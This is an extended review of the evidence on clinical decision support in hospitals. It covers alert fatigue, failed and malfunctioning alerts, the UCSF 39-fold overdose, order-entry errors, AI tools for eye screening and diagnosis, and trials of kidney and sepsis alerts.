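Ancker and colleagues tested several versions of these ideas on about 1.6 million alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. But for each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

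If each additional reminder causes the 30% drop in the acceptance rate, adding one can reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per appointment and accepts 20% of them accepts an average of 0.6. With a fourth reminder, the rate drops to 14% and the average to 0.56. The clinician may also act on the new reminder instead of a more important one.

Ancker and colleagues found that responses started high and then declined for only one of six new reminders, the pattern expected if exposure alone dulled people's attention. That reminder was about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study the team cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

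The evidence favours learned irrelevance over workload, but not decisively. Appointments per year are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is at a given moment, and the logs did not record time pressure or interruptions. Clinicians may also override repeats for reasons other than fatigue. A doctor who has already decided that a drug's benefit outweighs the risk of an interaction has no reason to decide differently when the same warning appears at the next renewal. In the New York data, if a clinician overrode a drug alert the first time, the chance of overriding the repeats was 99.9%. Removing those repeats would probably do little harm, whether or not they cause fatigue.

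### A heart-failure alert that lasted less than eight weeks

In 2006, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center tried out a new alert at one of its community hospitals. *Analysis of a Failed Clinical Decision Support System* (Wadhwa, Fridsma and colleagues, 2008) explains that hospitals had to meet four national standards for patients with heart failure, including a test of heart function, a suitable drug and written discharge instructions. A nurse had been reading charts and attaching paper reminders. The new system was supposed to find the patients automatically and prompt their doctors.

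The system used five rules to identify patients who might have heart failure. One checked the patient's history for heart failure, and the others checked for orders that often accompany it, such as a chest X-ray together with an ultrasound scan of the heart, or a single intravenous dose of a diuretic. When a doctor opened a matching patient's chart, an alert appeared. The doctor was supposed to open a form, confirm or deny heart failure, return to the alert, and then open and complete a separate set of orders.

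The rules fired for 503 patients, of whom 54 had heart failure as their main diagnosis, a positive predictive value of 11%. They missed 14 patients they should have caught, so the sensitivity was 79% (54 of 68). That figure overstates the system's coverage, because the designers had excluded anyone already taking one of the recommended drugs. This removed 44 of the hospital's 112 patients with a main diagnosis of heart failure, though they still needed discharge instructions and the heart test. The system prompted doctors about only 48% of the patients the standards covered (54 of 112).

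The 11% figure probably understates how well the rules performed, though. Some of the 449 patients counted as false positives had heart failure as a secondary diagnosis. Hospital coders separate primary from secondary diagnoses after the patient has gone home, so no rule could have done so reliably when the alert fired. Doctors were still right to find the alerts excessive, because the rules fired 3,023 times for those 449 patients, or nearly seven times each on average.

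Doctors did not respond to the first alert for 63% of patients. Some probably thought another specialist was responsible for the patient's heart. If they closed the alert without completing the form, it could return the next time they opened the chart. Doctors also learned that completing the form stopped the alerts, whether or not they went on to the orders. Of 16 patients whose heart failure they confirmed on the form, six went home with neither the recommended drug nor a documented reason for leaving it out.

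After three weeks of complaints, the team switched off the rule that caused most of the alerts, and withdrew the whole system less than five weeks later. It then reused many of the same rules to produce a daily list of possible heart-failure patients for a case manager, who read the charts, dismissed the false alarms and contacted doctors only when something was missing. Compliance with the standards rose above 95%, compared with 60% to 90% at the medical center's hospitals before the pilot. There was no control group, and higher compliance does not necessarily mean better health. But the result suggests that rules too inaccurate to justify interrupting doctors can still be useful to someone whose job is to check the patients they flag.

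### Rules that break without anyone noticing

The Pittsburgh doctors complained within weeks because the alerts were annoying. When an alert stops appearing, there is nothing to complain about. In *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (2016), Adam Wright and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

| Alert | What went wrong | Effect |
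|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | Another system changed its code for the drug | Alert stopped working |
| Lead tests for young children | Someone accidentally edited the rule | Alert stopped working |
| Many different alerts | The hospital upgraded its health record software | Alerts appeared for the wrong patients |
| Aspirin and similar drugs | An outside drug classification system malfunctioned | Alert recommended a drug to patients already taking one |

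An alert for patients taking amiodarone, which can damage the thyroid, was broken for more than three years. Wright discovered the fault by chance when the alert did not appear during a demonstration of the system. The number of alerts had declined gradually, with no sudden drop to notice, because patients who had started the drug before its code changed still had the old code in their records.

Wright's team also surveyed hospitals' chief medical information officers. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. The legal study *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes the team's conclusion that hospitals' testing and monitoring were "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users".

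In a later paper, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright and colleagues analysed 68 cases from 14 sites. The most common causes were mistakes in designing or building the rule and new terms that the rule did not include. The sites most often discovered malfunctions through users' reports. Hospitals that rely on such reports will hear about unwanted alerts much sooner than missing ones, so this collection probably undercounts the rules that have stopped working.

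Small errors in a list can break a rule. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions related to how patients take a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body. The rule might then treat an eye drop like a tablet and warn about an interaction that can't happen. It might also count a cream as the treatment a patient needs and fail to show an alert.

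### The 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, took 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The software worked as designed and displayed warnings about the dose.

The boy had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a routine examination of his bowel. He regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic. Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that a young doctor had entered the order by body weight, in milligrams per kilogram. A pharmacist asked her to change it so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one pill. She typed 160, but the form had kept the units from the earlier order, so she had actually ordered 160 mg for each kilogram of the boy's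 weight. For someone weighing about 38.5 kg, that comes to:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, or 38.5 pills

The doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed the alerts that followed. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports that the software did not separate serious errors from trivial ones. The warning about a 39-fold overdose therefore did not stand out from the many unimportant ones.

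The order then went to a robot, which sealed the pills in barcoded packets. The surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) argues in *How does a 16-year-old boy receive 38 times the normal dose* that a pharmacist counting out 38½ pills by hand would probably have questioned the order. This seems likely, although handwritten orders also caused plenty of errors.

A nurse working on an unfamiliar ward was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. The dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she scanned a pill instead, and the screen confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the pills. He later felt numb all over, and after some hours he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

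The nurse's reliance on the scan is a clear example of automation bias, but the scan could not have shown whether the dose was safe. It checks only whether a drug matches the order, and these pills exactly matched a mistaken order, which the robot had also used. The alert was the only automatic check that compared the dose with a safe amount, and alert fatigue had already made it ineffective. Several seemingly independent safeguards therefore depended heavily on one warning that staff had learned to ignore.

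### What logs and incident reports leave out

An alert log records what a doctor clicked, which may not reflect what happened to the patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes doctors who appeared to accept a warning and then ordered the same drug again. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, but a simpler analysis would have counted the alert as a success. The log also can't show how many alerts should have appeared but didn't.

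Incident reports describe more of what happened, but they exist only when someone notices an error and writes it down. Grissinger reviewed 583 Pennsylvania reports from 2013 and 2014 of medication errors involving overrides. In 77% of them, staff had overridden a dispensing cabinet. This usually means taking out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, and there may be no warning to dismiss. Only 70 reports involved the software that doctors and pharmacists use to enter orders. In 13 of those, the prescriber and the pharmacist had both overridden the same kind of alert, as in San Francisco.

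In one case Grissinger describes, a doctor ordered a drug closely related to heparin for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy, and overrode the alert with the comment "Give not a true allergy". By the next morning the patient's platelets, which help blood clot, had fallen dangerously low. In another case, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field and overrode the resulting alert, and the patient received nearly six times the intended dose of heparin. Most of the reports did not include a reason for the override.

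Only two of the 583 errors were reported as harmful. This doesn't show how dangerous overrides are, because nobody knows how many harmful ones went unreported. Staff may also attribute the harm to something else. Wachter told PSNet that 6% of the errors in a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors had been attributed to technology, which he thought was probably too low. If a doctor misses a vital alert after seeing 57 others that day, he said, the report may not describe the error as technological. He added that a nurse with doubts could once have tapped the doctor on the shoulder, but the doctor may now be typing two floors away.

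## Field studies of clinicians using the systems

An alert log may show that a doctor closed a warning after two seconds, but not that three other patients were standing in the room. Researchers have to watch clinicians at work to learn that, and they can also uncover problems that nobody had thought to measure. In *Advancing Clinical Decision Support*, a review for the US government, Byrne, Sherry and colleagues call decision support "sociotechnical", meaning that its effects depend on how the software combines with an organisation's routines and relationships, and that nobody can fully predict these effects by testing the software alone.

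### How an ordering system created new errors

Most drug alerts appear in computerised ordering systems, where doctors enter orders for drugs and tests. Early studies found that these systems reduced medication errors by 17% to 81%, though most counted potential errors. In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues looked instead for errors that such a system made more likely. From 2002 to 2004 they studied the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. They interviewed staff, ran focus groups and followed doctors and nurses at work, then used what they learned to write a survey for doctors in training. Of those who used the system, 88% (261 doctors) replied.

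The team identified 22 types of error risk. One involved the list of doses on the ordering screen. The list accurately showed the units in which the pharmacy stocked each drug, but these were not a guide to dosing. If the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets of a drug usually taken in doses of 20 or 30 mg, a doctor who rarely prescribed it might see "10 mg" and assume that was a normal dose. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005), a summary of the research, reports that 73% to 82% of the doctors had misused the display in this way in the previous three months, and 10% to 14% did so daily.

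Another risk arose because the hospital had computerised only part of its process for approving antibiotics. Doctors needed a specialist's approval for certain antibiotics and had to get it again three days later. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker in the patient's paper chart. But doctors now wrote their orders on the computer, which had no reminder, so they could miss the sticker and let the treatment lapse. Of the doctors surveyed, 83% had seen at least one unintended gap in antibiotic treatment, and 13% said they saw one every day.

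The system also separated ordering a new drug from cancelling an old one, and a single patient's drugs could take up 20 screens. A doctor who wanted to change a dose could therefore order the new dose without cancelling the old one. About half of the doctors reported delays of several hours in cancelling a drug. Warnings about drug interactions appeared only on the pharmacy's computer, where the doctor choosing the drug could not see them.

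*Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) reports quick objections to Koppel's study. Eclipsys, which made the system, said it was a first-generation product that the company no longer sold. Other critics pointed out that the system's design dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had since replaced it. David Bates, whose own research had found that computerised ordering could cut medication errors by up to 80%, said Koppel's team had not measured whether errors rose or fell overall.

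Bates's objection is the stronger one. The survey counted doctors who remembered a problem, and several may have remembered the same one. Pharmacists and nurses may also have caught many of the mistakes before they reached a patient. The study therefore does not show that paper was safer, and Koppel did not say it was. He accepted that newer systems had fixed many of the faults, but said he had seen them introduce others. The San Francisco overdose supports him, because it happened nine years after the Philadelphia hospital replaced its system and began with an order form that kept the wrong units.

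### The revolt at Cedars-Sinai

In October 2002, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles introduced an ordering system it had built itself, then suspended it the following January. The system was meant to replace paper orders and warn doctors about dangerous drug interactions. Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003), which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, says that more than 400 doctors voted to urge the hospital to stop using the system until its problems were fixed.

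The doctors said the system created too much work and endangered patients. In one case, a man with heart failure did not get the pills his doctor had ordered until he mentioned it to a nurse. In another, a baby received a local anaesthetic for a circumcision a day early. Hospital officials denied that the system was unsafe but agreed that it was hard to use and that entering orders took too long.

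Two incidents aren't enough to settle the disagreement about safety, because paper orders also get lost. The evidence about workflow is firmer because both sides agreed on it. The hospital's own review later found problems with both clinical and administrative workflows, according to eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004). Fixing them was slow. California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006* reports that the hospital had asked its IT department for a plan and had looked at other systems without choosing one.

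Like Cedars-Sinai, a large Dutch university hospital halted the full introduction of its ordering system. Researchers were studying the system at the time, according to an abstract in OHSU's *CPOE Bibliography* (2019).

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening model had a much better record in tests, and the company sent researchers to see how it worked in clinics in Thailand. The model looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, then waited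 another week or two for results.

Google's model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Over eight months, Beede's team regularly visited 11 clinics where nurses were using it.

The model often gave no result. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones, a sensible precaution when a missed case can lead to blindness. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, so even someone with healthy eyes might lose a day's pay because the screening room was poorly lit.

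The clinics also had to upload every image for processing, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

During the study, the researchers changed the rules for rejected images so that eye specialists reviewed them alongside the patients' medical records and referred only the patients who seemed to need it (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients unnecessary journeys without any change to the model, but it took up specialists' time, which the model was supposed to save.

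Some nurses did very well with the tool. One had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with it. Several nurses hoped it would help them with doctors who dismissed their readings of the images. "They don't believe us," one said. A doctor might take a nurse's reading more seriously if the model agreed with it, even when the nurse learned nothing new from the model.

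Google Research says that it and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia have used the model for more than a million screenings since the study.

### "Brilliant Doctor" in rural China

In early 2019, clinics in Pinggu, a rural district of Beijing, began using a diagnostic program called Brilliant Doctor. It appeared beside the patient's electronic health record and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. About six months later, Wang, Wang and colleagues spent ten days observing work at the clinics and interviewed 22 clinicians for *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021). Six of the district's 18 clinics had agreed to take part.

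Clinicians could either type notes into the record as usual while the program updated its suggestions, or click through about 50 questions on symptoms, history, diet and mood. Clicking through the questions took at least ten minutes, but a typical visit lasted two to four. One participant said that a doctor might see 75 patients a day, so doing this for every patient would have taken more than twelve hours. Clinicians rarely used the program, and they typed their notes when they did.

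The system's designers had assumed that a doctor listens, makes notes, reaches a diagnosis and then chooses a treatment, in that order. In Pinggu the doctors did most of this at once. By the time they had finished typing the symptoms, they had usually decided on the diagnosis and kept typing. Participants also estimated that 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or a hospital referral, neither of which usually required a detailed diagnosis.

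Even good suggestions could be useless to these clinics. The program might recommend a CT scan, but none of the six clinics had a scanner. It recommended drugs that the clinic's pharmacy did not stock, and it did not account for what a patient could afford. The rules also barred the clinics from making some diagnoses. A doctor who suspected hypertension could record only that the patient had high blood pressure and needed further tests, and had to refer the patient elsewhere.

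Most of the clinicians nevertheless spoke well of the program. They liked its search engine for drug information, its warnings about incompatible drugs and its examples of similar cases from leading hospitals. Some used its list of diagnoses to check their own, especially when a patient had something unusual. A survey limited to whether they found the program useful would have made it look successful. The observations showed that it was useful for occasional questions, although its designers had meant it to be used in every consultation.

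Some clinicians also disliked being led through a fixed series of questions. One said the program seemed designed to replace doctors. Byrne and colleagues list concern about autonomy among the reasons for low demand for decision support, along with slow or awkward software and the legal consequences of following or overriding advice. In Pinggu, this concern is hard to separate from the lack of time because the feature that most threatened doctors' independence was also the slowest.

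### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which stayed accurate at other hospitals, also needed a lot of human help. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its use in Duke's emergency department for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). Emergency doctors got the model's warnings from nurses on the rapid response team, which helps patients who suddenly get worse. The nurses monitored risk scores on a tablet and, when a patient's risk was high, phoned the patient's doctor, who decided whether to treat for sepsis.

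Duke had planned the phone calls, but the nurses had to work out how to make them effective. They read the patient's chart first so they could discuss the case as well as the score, and they learned to choose a good moment to call. They also had to be tactful, because nurses do not normally phone doctors to suggest a diagnosis. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", the effort of fitting a new technology into relationships and routines it has disrupted. They argue that organisations often overlook this work even though the technology depends on it.

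The arrangement resembles the one in Pittsburgh, where a case manager checked the heart-failure list. In both hospitals, someone with time set aside for the task handled an imperfect program's output before it reached a busy doctor. A hospital that bought Sepsis Watch without providing nurses for this role would install only part of the system Duke used. The fieldwork cannot show how much the nurses improved patients' health, since that would require a comparison with patients whose doctors received the warnings directly.

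### Forms of workflow mismatch

These cases involve four main kinds of mismatch, and they differ in who can fix them.

Vendors can fix many timing problems. The Philadelphia system showed allergy information only after the doctor had ordered the drug, and a software change could have moved it earlier. Sometimes a hospital's own rules cause the delay. Byrne and colleagues describe a hospital whose ordering system blocked drug orders until staff had registered the patient, which delayed treatment.

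The burden of entering data, which was also a problem for MYCIN, is harder to remove. Brilliant Doctor could read the health record, but it lacked some information because it was not properly connected to the laboratory's system. Much of the other information it needed was never recorded, because doctors did not have time to ask all the questions and the clinics were short of the nurses who would normally take a patient's history and blood pressure.

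That shortage is partly a problem of how work is divided, so hospitals and clinics have to decide who will do the extra work. One Pinggu doctor suggested putting the program in the lobby, where it could ask patients the screening questions before they saw anyone. Duke gave the extra work to nurses who already had experience with very sick patients.

The last kind, a lack of capacity to act on the advice, may be impossible for either the vendor or the clinic to fix. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), a later study of Google's model there, reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients were referred, for reasons that included eye disease, poor vision and unusable images. At that rate, meeting the national target would mean about 850,000 referrals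 a year. If the 200 retinal specialists had to see all of these patients, each would have about 17 more appointments every working day. Other eye doctors could take many of them, but faster screening alone would mostly shift the wait from having photographs read to getting an appointment.

Patients also have to attend those appointments. T.Y. Alvin Liu and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins had already found that AI screening increased referrals. A referral does not guarantee that a patient will have the recommended eye exam, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) notes, so the team then studied whether AI screening also made patients more likely to have it. The team reports that the tool reduced disparities in eye care affecting African American adults with diabetes.

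### Whether "workflow" excuses a bad model

Vendors have an obvious reason to blame workflow when a product disappoints, since this puts the fault with the hospital. Changing how people use a model, without changing the model, can test that explanation. Pittsburgh's heart-failure rules irritated doctors as alerts but seem to have worked well as a daily list, so workflow was a large part of the problem. A different workflow at Michigan probably wouldn't have helped the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Its scores from before treatment were no better than guessing, so even Duke's nurses could not have used them for early warning.

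Clinicians said that Brilliant Doctor's suggestions were generally good, but that the first one was not always right and that the program's confidence in a diagnosis could be as low as 30%. Missing laboratory results and hurried notes may explain some of these problems, but not the program's poor coverage of wounds and fractures. One doctor also found that it recommended one pill a day of tamsulosin, a prostate drug, when the package instructions allowed one or two.

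Wang and colleagues did not measure the program's accuracy, so nobody can tell from their study how much of the trouble came from the model. To find out, researchers could run the program on both complete records and the notes doctors write in a three-minute visit. If it did well only on the complete records, the main problem would be the data. If it did badly on both, better integration would make its advice easier to get, but the advice would still be poor.

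The two explanations can also overlap, as they did in Thailand. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that Google's model was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened patients' sight, so it was good at diagnosis. But a model that rejects 20% of images and is correct on 95% of the rest would give a correct answer for only 76% of patients. Either better lighting or a model that could read darker images would raise that figure. A clinic that can't change its lighting needs the better model, so for that clinic the rejected images are a fault in the model.

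## Effects on patients in trials and before-and-after studies

Most controlled trials of decision support have found that clinicians who had the software gave more patients the care it recommended. Far fewer have found that patients lived longer or stayed healthier. In a few studies, patients did worse.

### Gains in recommended care

Two reviews published in early 2005 found that decision support improved clinicians' performance in most trials. Kawamoto and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, found that the software significantly improved practice in 68% of 70 randomised trials. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, reviewed 100 controlled trials and called a system successful if at least half of the outcomes measured had improved significantly.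 By that standard, clinicians' performance improved in 62 of 97 trials. Reminders about vaccination, screening and other preventive care succeeded most often, in 16 of 21 trials, while diagnostic systems succeeded in 4 of 10.

Patients' health improved in only 7 of the 52 trials that measured it. If none of the systems had an effect, chance would have produced about one such result, so some of the seven improvements were probably real. In one trial, 70% of patients whose doctors had the software got their blood pressure under control, compared with 52% of the other patients.

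Garg and colleagues also found that systems succeeded in 74% of the trials run by their own developers and in 28% of the rest. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of 162 randomised trials in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013). They suggest that developers may be less willing to publish failures, but also that they know best how to fit a system into clinical decisions. Either way, a hospital buying a finished product should expect a success rate closer to 28%.

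Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, measured how much the software improved care in 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. On average, it raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so the software would bring the share to about 45% and leave more than half without it. Even when the team used only the best result from each trial, the average gain was 8.5 points.

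Results varied very widely around that average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of at least 10 points, and one reported 62. By the usual statistical measure, about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the trials rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any one system will perform. It is also of little use for judging sepsis models or image readers, because Kwan and colleagues excluded specialised diagnostic systems and programs separate from the health record. Most of the systems they reviewed gave prompts about drugs, tests and vaccines.

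### Why better care may not show up as better health

Thirty of the trials in Kwan and colleagues' review reported clinical results such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding, readmission or death. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next year from 4% to 3%, and a reminder raises the share of eligible patients who take it by the average 5.8 points. The reminder then lowers the overall rate of heart attacks by

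0.058 × 1 percentage point = 0.058 percentage points

or about one heart attack for every 1,700 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a trial would need roughly 1.6 million patients in each group, which is more than all 122 trials had between them. A cheap reminder of this kind could easily be worth having even though no realistic trial would show that it had saved anybody. Kwan and colleagues make a similar point about vaccination and cancer screening, where a small increase matters across a whole population.

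This defence is much weaker for blood pressure, because drugs can lower it within weeks and researchers can measure it in every patient. In the trials that reported it, decision support lowered the median diastolic pressure (the second number in a reading) by 1 mm Hg and raised the systolic pressure (the first) by the same amount, changes too small to matter much to a patient.

Some recommended care is also only loosely connected to health. Documentation improved by 7.1 points in Kwan and colleagues' analysis, more than prescribing did, but better documentation does not necessarily make patients healthier. Even when a treatment works, the result depends on how ill the patients are and whether they follow it, and it may take longer to appear than the trial lasts. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings*, a review that found no evidence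 of an effect on patients, gives these reasons and accepts that measuring care can be enough if research has already shown that the care improves health.

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* that low use of the software could also explain some of the disappointing results, and that researchers had not studied use systematically. Some trials may therefore have found no benefit because clinicians seldom opened the advice, even if it was good.

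### Children's deaths in Pittsburgh and Seattle

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved all its orders onto a commercial computer system in six days. Its doctors expected fewer deaths. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) found that the death rate had more than doubled among children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no increase in deaths at a Seattle intensive care unit that had installed software from the same vendor, Cerner.

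| Patients | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, transferred children | 2.80% (39 of 1,394) | 6.57% (36 of 548) |
| Seattle, all children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle, transferred children in intensive care | 9.6% | 6.29% |

Of the 548 Pittsburgh children, 36 died, compared with about 15 who would have died at the old rate. After adjustment for how ill the children were and other risk factors, the odds of death were still 3.28 times as high as before.

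The staff had a plausible explanation for what went wrong. Previously, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), they could write orders while a child was still on the way to the hospital. With the new system, they could not enter orders until someone had registered the child. Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that a single order for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, while writing it by hand took seconds. While the pharmacist was working on an order, the doctor could not add another, even if the child was getting worse. Nurses could no longer take urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed before the order had gone through the computer.

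The Hospitalist also mentions an earlier study from the same hospital, which found that the system had reduced harm from drugs. Both findings could be right, because extra checks by a nurse and a pharmacist catch mistakes but also delay treatment. A delay of some minutes does most patients no harm, but it may seriously harm a child in shock. Carcillo thought the software would probably work well for patients who did not need drugs urgently.

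A before-and-after study can't prove any of this, as Han and colleagues acknowledged. They had only five months of data from after the change, which would include the time when staff were slowest with the new screens. They compared those months with the same five months of the previous year, so winter illnesses don't explain the result, but something else at the hospital may have changed that autumn.

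The Seattle result doesn't refute theirs, because only 284 of the Seattle children had come from other hospitals and about 20 of them died, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In a 2006 commentary, *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and other specialists in ordering systems called the two studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and the hospitals' methods of introducing the software differed so much. Del Beccaro and colleagues attributed their own hospital's experience to careful preparation and support. Stanford Children's later announced, in *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality*, that deaths had fallen after its hospital introduced computerised ordering.

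Three hospitals reported three different results from broadly the same kind of product. Most likely, an ordering system can kill patients if the way a hospital introduces it delays urgent treatment, and this is avoidable. But the evidence from Stanford and Pittsburgh is of the same type, so it would be a mistake to credit Stanford's lower death rate to the software while blaming Pittsburgh's higher one on the rollout.

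### Harm in randomised trials

Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a possible remedy for alert fatigue, an alert that clinicians could not easily dismiss, in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians published in 2010. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered either warfarin, which prevents blood clots, or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose, for a patient already taking the other. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so the combination can cause serious bleeding. According to Roshanov and colleagues, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician confirmed that the patient had a particular type of pneumonia or rang the pharmacist. In the control group, pharmacists rang the prescriber instead.

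As the alert's designers intended, clinicians gave up the order more often in the intervention group, after 57.2% of alerts against 13.5% in the control group. But Penn Medicine reports that the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it, though none came to harm. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* puts the longest delay at three days.

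There were 342 alerts, about 194 of them in the intervention group. The blocking alert therefore stopped around 85 more orders than phone calls would have, but it delayed four treatments. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial was too small to measure. The board could see the four delays and knew what had caused them, but nobody could identify a patient whom the alert had saved from bleeding. Stopping the trial was still reasonable, because a patient who goes three days without treatment for a clot or a severe infection may die, and the designers could have provided an easier way around the block.

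In a more worrying trial, more patients died at some hospitals when doctors received kidney alerts, for reasons that remain unexplained. The alerts were for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that a computer can detect from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. F. Perry Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system to have their doctors see an alert or not (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 2021). Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or got worse, so overall the alert made no difference. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care.

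Only 765 patients were at those two hospitals, and if researchers divide a trial into enough subgroups, one will look alarming by chance. The difference was larger than chance would often produce, but the team found no change in treatment that explained it. One speculative explanation is that the alert warned doctors of a problem without identifying its cause, so those who felt pressed to act chose the wrong treatment more often. A dehydrated patient with failing kidneys needs fluids, for example, but fluids may harm a patient whose kidneys are failing because of a weak heart. The safest conclusion is that an alert cannot be assumed harmless just because it only gives accurate information.

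Results for kidney alerts also depended on the type of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a later randomised trial, notes that 7 of 10 non-randomised studies had found benefits for patients, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and one, from 2015, found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards. In *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a South American teaching hospital reports fewer deaths after it introduced an alert with a set of recommended steps. The steps may explain the fall in deaths. But more of the patients in the later period had only mild kidney injury, which could be either an effect of the programme or a reason it looked successful.

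*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more visits from kidney specialists, more dialysis and fewer prescriptions of painkillers that damage the kidneys. With alerts, the injury was less likely to progress, but patients were no less likely to die.

### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

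The best evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a trial in Saudi Arabia, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, 2024). It used a simple score called qSOFA, which gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Two points set off the alert. Forty-five wards in five hospitals began without the alert and switched it on at randomly chosen times, a design called a stepped wedge. Until a ward switched it on, the computer recorded alerts without showing them to staff.

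The trial covered 60,055 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. Doctors were also more likely to measure lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours. But with the alert, more patients needed emergency resuscitation calls, began dialysis, or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics.

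In a stepped-wedge trial, unlike an ordinary randomised trial, patients with the alert mostly come later than patients without it, so the analysis has to separate the alert's effect from everything else that changed over time. This trial ran from 2019 to 2021, when COVID-19 changed a great deal. Randomising when the alert was introduced helps, but the result still depends on the adjustment for these changes more than is ideal.

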